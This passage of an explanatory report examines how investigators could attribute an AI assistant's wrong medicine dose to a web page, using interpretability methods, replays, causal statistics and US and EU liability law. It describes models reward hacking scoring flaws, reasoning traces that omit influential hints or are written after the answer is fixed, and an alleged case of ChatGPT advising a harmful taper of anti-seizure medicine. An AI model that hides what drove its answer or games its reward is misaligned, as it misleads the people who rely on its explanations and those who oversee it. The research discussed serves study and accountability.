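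*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This check matters because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently.

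The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest replacement for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. For a smaller model, the best replacement matched the original's next-token prediction in only half of a set of test cases. The graphs show the unexplained remainder as error nodes, which accounted for about 39 percent of the influence on the output in one example from the smaller model.

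The graphs also don't explain attention, which is a more serious gap for the medicine case. They show what information moved between tokens but not why the model selected it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of the overdose might similarly show that "30 mg" on the page contributed to "6", but not why the model relied on that figure even though the page described another product.

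Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model deliberately trained to favour things that flawed scoring systems reward, including chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The researchers had already found features that represented these scoring flaws, but the graph showed only a weak path from them to the answer, and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Yet when the researchers strongly suppressed the scoring-flaw features, the answer changed to "vegetables". An investigator who looked only at the strongest path in the graph would have dismissed a factor that could change the answer.

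A trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand an attribution graph, and longer to confirm that understanding with interventions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates some of the labelling, but the researchers tested the method on one model and 15 reference graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that graphs of wrong reasoning steps differ in structure from graphs of correct ones. The differences vary by type of task, so a detector trained on arithmetic might not recognise a mix-up between two medicines.

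Failing to find a suspicious path is weak evidence that none exists. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters.

### Reading the reasoning trace

The reasoning trace is by far the easiest of these sources to examine, since anyone who has the record can read it. But even a trace that calculates 6 mL from the page's 30 mg per mL may leave out what determined the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it.

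Researchers test whether a model's reasoning trace shows what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that favours a particular option. If the model gives the hinted answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), experiments in 2023 and 2025 found that models often used a hint without mentioning it.

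In a newer experiment, *Lie to Me* (2026), traces acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time according to one automated judge and 82.6 percent according to another. The gap shows how hard it is to decide what counts as acknowledgment. Traces were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. A parent's remark, "it's usually 6 mL, isn't it?", might therefore affect the dose without appearing in the trace.

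Acknowledgments of the hint appeared in 93 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its visible answers. For two other models, they appeared in 97.8 percent of traces and 3 to 5 percent of answers. An investigator who sees only the answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgments.

A reasoning trace can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open models internally committed to an answer with when that answer appeared in the text. The two often didn't match, most often because the model had committed earlier and kept generating reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues saw a related pattern in one of their graphs, where the model started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that fit it.

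Traces tend to be more reliable when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem, according to earlier studies summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A large model can divide 180 by 30 without written steps, so the trace of the overdose may be unreliable. The investigator can test it by changing "30 mg" to "90 mg" only in the trace and letting the model finish the answer many times. If the model still usually gives 6 millilitres, the written calculation probably did not determine the dose.

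## What standard of evidence supports blaming a cause

Suppose the replays, the server tests and the reasoning trace all point to the page about the weaker product. Whether that is enough to blame the page depends on what someone wants to do with the finding.

Engineers need the least certainty. If a check on product strength costs $10,000 and another overdose would cost $1 million, the check is worth adding even if it has a 5 percent chance of preventing one, because the expected saving is $50,000. A company that reports to a regulator can also name a suspected cause, since the EU's reporting duties can begin when a causal link is reasonably likely.

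Civil courts apply a higher standard, which in the United States is usually a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a claim is more likely true than not. For punitive damages, many states require "clear and convincing" evidence. A German judge has to be convinced that a fact is true, so a 51 percent chance is not enough, though some doubt may remain. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and usually also proof of a person's state of mind, such as recklessness, which a replay cannot provide because it doesn't show what a manager knew.

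### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who blame an assistant for an injury often combine three claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the medicine case | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The page caused the answer | Replays with and without the page | A server fault, or an error that would have happened anyway |
| The assistant was defective | A high error rate on dosing questions, or a cheap safeguard that the phone maker left out | Proof that the assistant was as safe as people could reasonably expect |
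| The answer caused the injury | The time of the chat, the syringe, a blood test and a doctor's opinion | A misread syringe, or an illness that explains the hospital stay |

The parent may be able to win a lawsuit without proving that the page caused the answer. It could be enough to show that the assistant as a whole was defective and that its answer led to the overdose. The page matters more when the phone maker, the provider and the publisher argue about who should pay. Proof that the page caused the answer does not show that the assistant was defective, because every assistant makes errors.

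Lawyers further divide the claim about the injury into two questions. General causation is whether three times the right dose can make a child this ill, and specific causation is whether it did so in this case. A blood test taken when the child arrived at the hospital would be better evidence on both questions than any server log.

Uncertainty also accumulates when blame depends on more than one finding. If there is a 70 percent chance that the assistant was defective and a 70 percent chance that its answer caused the injury, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49 percent. US courts generally apply the standard of proof to each element separately, so the parent could still win, but an investigator writing for engineers should give the combined figure.

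### From a rate to a single answer

The probability of causation is the chance that a given factor, and not something else, brought about this particular event. Investigators can estimate it with the excess fraction:

excess fraction = 1 − (rate without the factor ÷ rate with the factor)

In the invented replays, the error rate was 2.3 percent with the page and 0.2 percent without it, so the excess fraction is 1 − 0.2/2.3, or 91 percent. In 1,000 answers with the page, there would be 23 errors, about 21 of which would not have happened without the page.

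Both rates are estimates, so the investigator should also calculate the fraction from the ends of their intervals that make it smallest. With 1.7 percent and 0.51 percent, it falls to 70 percent. This is a harsh test because it assumes that both estimates are wrong in the direction that overstates the page's role. The interval for the ratio of the two rates, from about 4 to 32, gives a range of 75 to 97 percent.

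If a factor exactly doubles the rate, the excess fraction is 50 percent, so anything above a doubling seems to meet the "more likely than not" standard. Some US courts have used this rule in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects had to show that it more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat a doubling as useful evidence but don't require it.

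The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **The groups differ only in the suspected factor.** This is hard to ensure with patients, because people who take a drug may differ from people who don't. It is much easier with replays, in which the investigator changes the context and the computer draws new random numbers.
- **The rate applies to this case.** A drug might triple the risk for a few patients and do nothing to the rest. Replays of the recorded context avoid most of this problem, but it returns if the provider tests only "similar" questions.
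- **The factor never prevents the harm.** Suppose the two errors per 1,000 answers without the page came from random draws that would have produced the right dose with it. The page would then have caused all 23 errors, so the true probability of causation would be 100 percent. If the other assumptions hold, 91 percent is therefore a minimum.
- **No untested cause remains.** Suppose the investigator still sees a 10 percent chance that a server fault would have produced "6" whatever the page said. The excess fraction then applies only to the other 90 percent, and the chance that the page was responsible falls from 91 to 82 percent, or from 70 to 63 percent in the unfavourable case.

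The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in 1988 that the excess fraction can miss cases of disease that an exposure caused. For example, a chemical that makes someone ill at 60 instead of at 70 has caused harm without adding to the number of people who ever fall ill.

Excess fractions also can't be read as shares of the blame, because they can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a new line in the system prompt, telling the assistant to check the strength, would cut the error rate with the page from 2.3 to 0.1 percent. The missing line then has an excess fraction of 96 percent. Adding the page's 91 percent gives 187 percent, because most of these overdoses required both the wrong page and the lack of the instruction. Each is a but-for cause of those overdoses, meaning they would not have happened without it.

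### Can statistics settle one event?

Critics of this reasoning object that a rate across many events doesn't establish what happened in one of them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator chosen at random has a 50.1 percent chance of having sneaked in, yet it would seem unjust for the organiser to win a lawsuit against every spectator on that basis.

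Massachusetts's highest court faced a similar problem in 1945. A driver said a bus had forced her off the road at night, and she sued the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The court ruled against her because the bus could have belonged to someone else.

The objection is strong when the evidence is a general figure. A provider may know that 60 percent of wrong doses across its service come from bad web pages and still know almost nothing about why this parent got a wrong answer. Replays are better evidence because they use the context the model received, and their results would have been different if that context had contained the right page. The number of unpaid seats at the rodeo, by contrast, is nearly the same whether or not a particular spectator paid.

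But replays with new random numbers can't distinguish between two parents who had the same context and received the same wrong answer, even if only one of them would have received it without the page. If the server saved the original random numbers, investigators can tell the two cases apart with a counterfactual replay, which reuses those numbers but removes the page. Epidemiologists can't do this, because nobody can rerun a patient's life without the drug.

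### Inferring a defect without finding it

US courts sometimes let a jury infer that a product was defective even though nobody can identify the defect. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, contains an influential version. It requires that the incident be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and that it not be solely the result of other causes.

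New York's highest court applied the doctrine in *Speller v. Sears* in 2003. A woman had died in a house fire, and her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring. The defendants said the fire started with grease on the stove. The court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had given evidence that the stove was not the source.

The doctrine would help the parent in one respect, since a user can't have damaged a model on the provider's servers. But a wrong answer is not obviously the result of a defect, because companies warn that their assistants make mistakes, whereas a refrigerator is never supposed to catch fire. The doctrine fits a breakdown such as ChatGPT's strings of nonsense in February 2024 better than a fluent answer with one wrong digit. It also usually requires that the defect existed when the product was sold, a requirement that is hard to apply to a service that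 changes every week.

The parent could instead argue that the design was defective. In many states, this requires evidence of a reasonable alternative design, such as adding the line about checking the strength. In the invented figures, that line would prevent 22 of every 23 errors. To test its effect, the parent's expert would need access to the model and the system prompt, so the argument may depend largely on what the court orders the companies to disclose.

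### Getting the tests into court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment spelled out that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. Many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. Judges also consider whether others can test a method, how often it errs and whether experts in the field accept it.

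Replays should do fairly well by these criteria. Another expert with the same model can repeat them, and their uncertainty is easy to calculate. An opponent would probably challenge the facts behind them, such as whether the provider ran the right version of the model. Training-data attribution is much weaker evidence, because its results can change from one training run to the next.

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when someone presents an AI system's output without an expert, a gap that a proposed Rule 707 would close. Proskauer's *Machine-generated evidence challenges the federal rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed. A year later, after mixed public comments, the committee decided not to proceed for now and revised the text. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably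 produced the evidence.

The rule would probably not affect the parent's chat, because the parent would present "6 millilitres" to show what the assistant wrote, not as an expert opinion about the dose. The rule could affect an investigator who has a language model sort 4,000 replays into right and wrong answers and submits the totals without an expert. The draft's explanatory note would have judges consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the system works, validation studies that show a low error rate may be enough.

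Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

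The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes, which could matter if the phone maker calls the parent's screenshot a fake. At present, the parent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the screenshot genuine. Under the draft, the phone maker would first have to present evidence that someone fabricated it with generative AI. The parent would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. The draft would not cover a screenshot altered by hand in an image editor. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

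### When a company has lost the evidence

Federal Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if the following conditions are met:

- The company had a duty to keep the data because it was facing a lawsuit or should have expected one.
- It failed to take reasonable steps to keep them.
- Nobody can restore or replace them.

If the loss of data harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is necessary to make up for it, such as extra evidence or payment of costs. The harshest penalties require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the data. With that proof, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost data were unfavourable to the company, or may decide the case against it. Negligence is not enough, so the judge in the Tesla case only ordered the company to pay costs.

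In the medicine case, the provider's log expired on day 30 and the parent complained on day 45. If neither company had reason to expect a claim before then, the deletion was routine and the court would have no reason to punish it. If the parent had reported the hospital stay on day 2, the phone maker should probably have expected a lawsuit. It would then have had to save its own records and perhaps request the provider's log, if its contract allowed that.

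The rule therefore gives companies little reason to keep records before a complaint. A provider that deletes everything after a day is usually safer from sanctions than one that keeps logs for a year and loses some during a lawsuit. California's state court rules also generally protect companies that lose data through routine deletion in good faith.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it includes those that go on sale on 9 December. Many summaries say "after 9 December", which was the wording before an official correction, the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU)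 2024/2853* (2026).

The phone maker could be liable even though it rents the model. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive would therefore cover the child's illness but not losses from a bad investment that an assistant recommended.

An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. The law firm CMS reports that many respondents to a public consultation before the reform saw this burden as an obstacle. The directive eases it in several ways.

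| Rule | What the parent must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 9) | Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets |
| Refusal to disclose | The company failed to comply with that order | The court presumes a defect |
| Breach of safety law | The product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes a defect |
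| Obvious malfunction | The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use | The court presumes a defect |
| Typical harm | The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The court presumes that the defect caused the harm |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The court presumes whichever is too difficult to prove |

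The last five rules come from Article 10. A company can rebut any of the presumptions.

The rule on excessive difficulty seems well suited to AI systems. The directive's introduction adds that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why its features make causation hard to prove. If the parent presents replays with an excess fraction of 70 to 91 percent, a court could well find it likely that the assistant's handling of the page led to the overdose.

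A calm answer of "6 millilitres" is probably not an obvious malfunction. The directive's example of one is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The presumption for breaches of safety law also covers products that lack a legally required logging function, but the AI Act does not require an ordinary chatbot to have one.

The disclosure rule has the same gap as Rule 37(e), because it covers only evidence the company has. A provider that deleted its log on day 30 could argue it has nothing to disclose, and it is unclear whether a court would count this as a failure to comply.

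Companies may also argue that a wrong answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise does not count information as a product. The parent could reply that an assistant is software that generates a new answer for each user, and the software was defective. No court has yet applied the new directive to this argument.

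Two judgments suggest that EU law allows statistical evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a product group with an unusually high failure rate. The Court of Justice held that a device from such a group could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, it let national courts infer both a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus. A high error rate across all dosing questions might therefore help to show that the assistant was defective. The comparison with pacemakers may be limited, though, because users can check the assistant's answer against a label, whereas a patient can't inspect a pacemaker.

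A directive takes full effect only through national law. In Germany, the Bundestag (parliament) held its first reading of the implementing bill on 4 March 2026, and the planned start date was 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). A Bundestag committee held a hearing in April. In a country that misses the deadline, the parent could not invoke the directive directly against a company, but the courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

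The directive does not help people who sue for negligence. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in such cases, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

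### What the chatbot lawsuits rest on

The best-known US cases concern long conversations rather than single answers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the conversations had caused the death.

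In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his suicide. They relied on chats they had found on his phone, and alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the product was safe enough and whether it had caused the death, and neither needed to know why the model had produced any particular sentence.

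The same San Francisco court now coordinates a group of cases called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, expects three suits it filed on 16 October to join them. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The organisation says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. This is evidence about the injury, meant to exclude other explanations for the death, and it does not show what in the system produced the answers.

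Several cases from 2026 concern medical advice and are closer to the children's medicine:

- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A Florida pastor says that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.
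- A man says that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

These are still allegations. The parents in the epilepsy case argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepted that argument, they might not need to explain why the model produced the schedule, but they would still have to show that their daughter followed it and that this led to her death. A chat log can prove what the model advised, but proving that someone followed the advice takes other evidence, such as pill counts or blood tests.

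A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responded that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even perfect records of how the model computed each answer would not settle whether the company had such a duty.

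These plaintiffs can point to months of conversation as a sign of bad design. The parent in the medicine case would have much less text, and a company can more easily dismiss one wrong number as a rare accident, so replays would matter more.

### A scale for findings

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the field has no clear vocabulary for communicating uncertainty. In their example of the fraudulent financial assistant, the firm's incident report marks each claim as high, medium or low confidence.

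Investigators of one-off failures could use a finer scale that ties each grade to particular records and tests.

| Grade | Records needed | Tests needed | Usually enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | A transcript or screenshot | The cause could have produced the answer, and no record contradicts it | Opening an investigation |
| Supported | Logs that show the suspected cause was present | A plausible mechanism that explains the answer better than at least one rival cause | A cheap engineering fix |
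| Probable | The full assembled context, model version and sampling settings | Replays that put the probability of causation above 50 percent, even at the unfavourable ends of the intervals | The causation part of a US civil claim |
| Highly probable | The same records with outside timestamps, plus server data | The same test with a threshold of 80 percent, tests of the main rival causes, and replays by an independent expert | Courts that require more than a preponderance |
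| Established | The random numbers and proof of the model version as well | An exact replay that reproduces the answer, and a counterfactual replay without the cause that does not | The causation part of a criminal case |

The 50 percent threshold comes from US civil law, and the 80 percent threshold is only a convention. Neither binds a court. A regulator can report findings of any grade if it labels them.

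If the investigator has only the parent's screenshot, the claim that the page caused the answer is "consistent with" the evidence. A search log that lists the page raises the claim to "supported". The 4,000 replays raise it to "probable" because they give an unfavourable figure of 70 percent, or 63 percent after allowing for a 10 percent chance of a server fault.

More replays alone would not raise the claim to the next grade. With ten times as many runs and the same error rates, the unfavourable figure would rise to 87 percent, but allowing for a possible server fault would reduce it to 78 percent. If tests on the original server then cut the chance of a fault to 1 percent, the figure would be 86 percent. With trustworthy timestamps and an independent expert, the claim would be "highly probable".

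The investigator should grade the defect and the injury in the same way, with tests suited to each. A blood test might establish that the child took too much of the drug, while the reason for the wrong answer is only "supported". If the investigator can't tell from the records whether the page, a server fault or chance caused the wrong answer, the finding should be "undetermined", and the report should list the missing records and the dates they expired.
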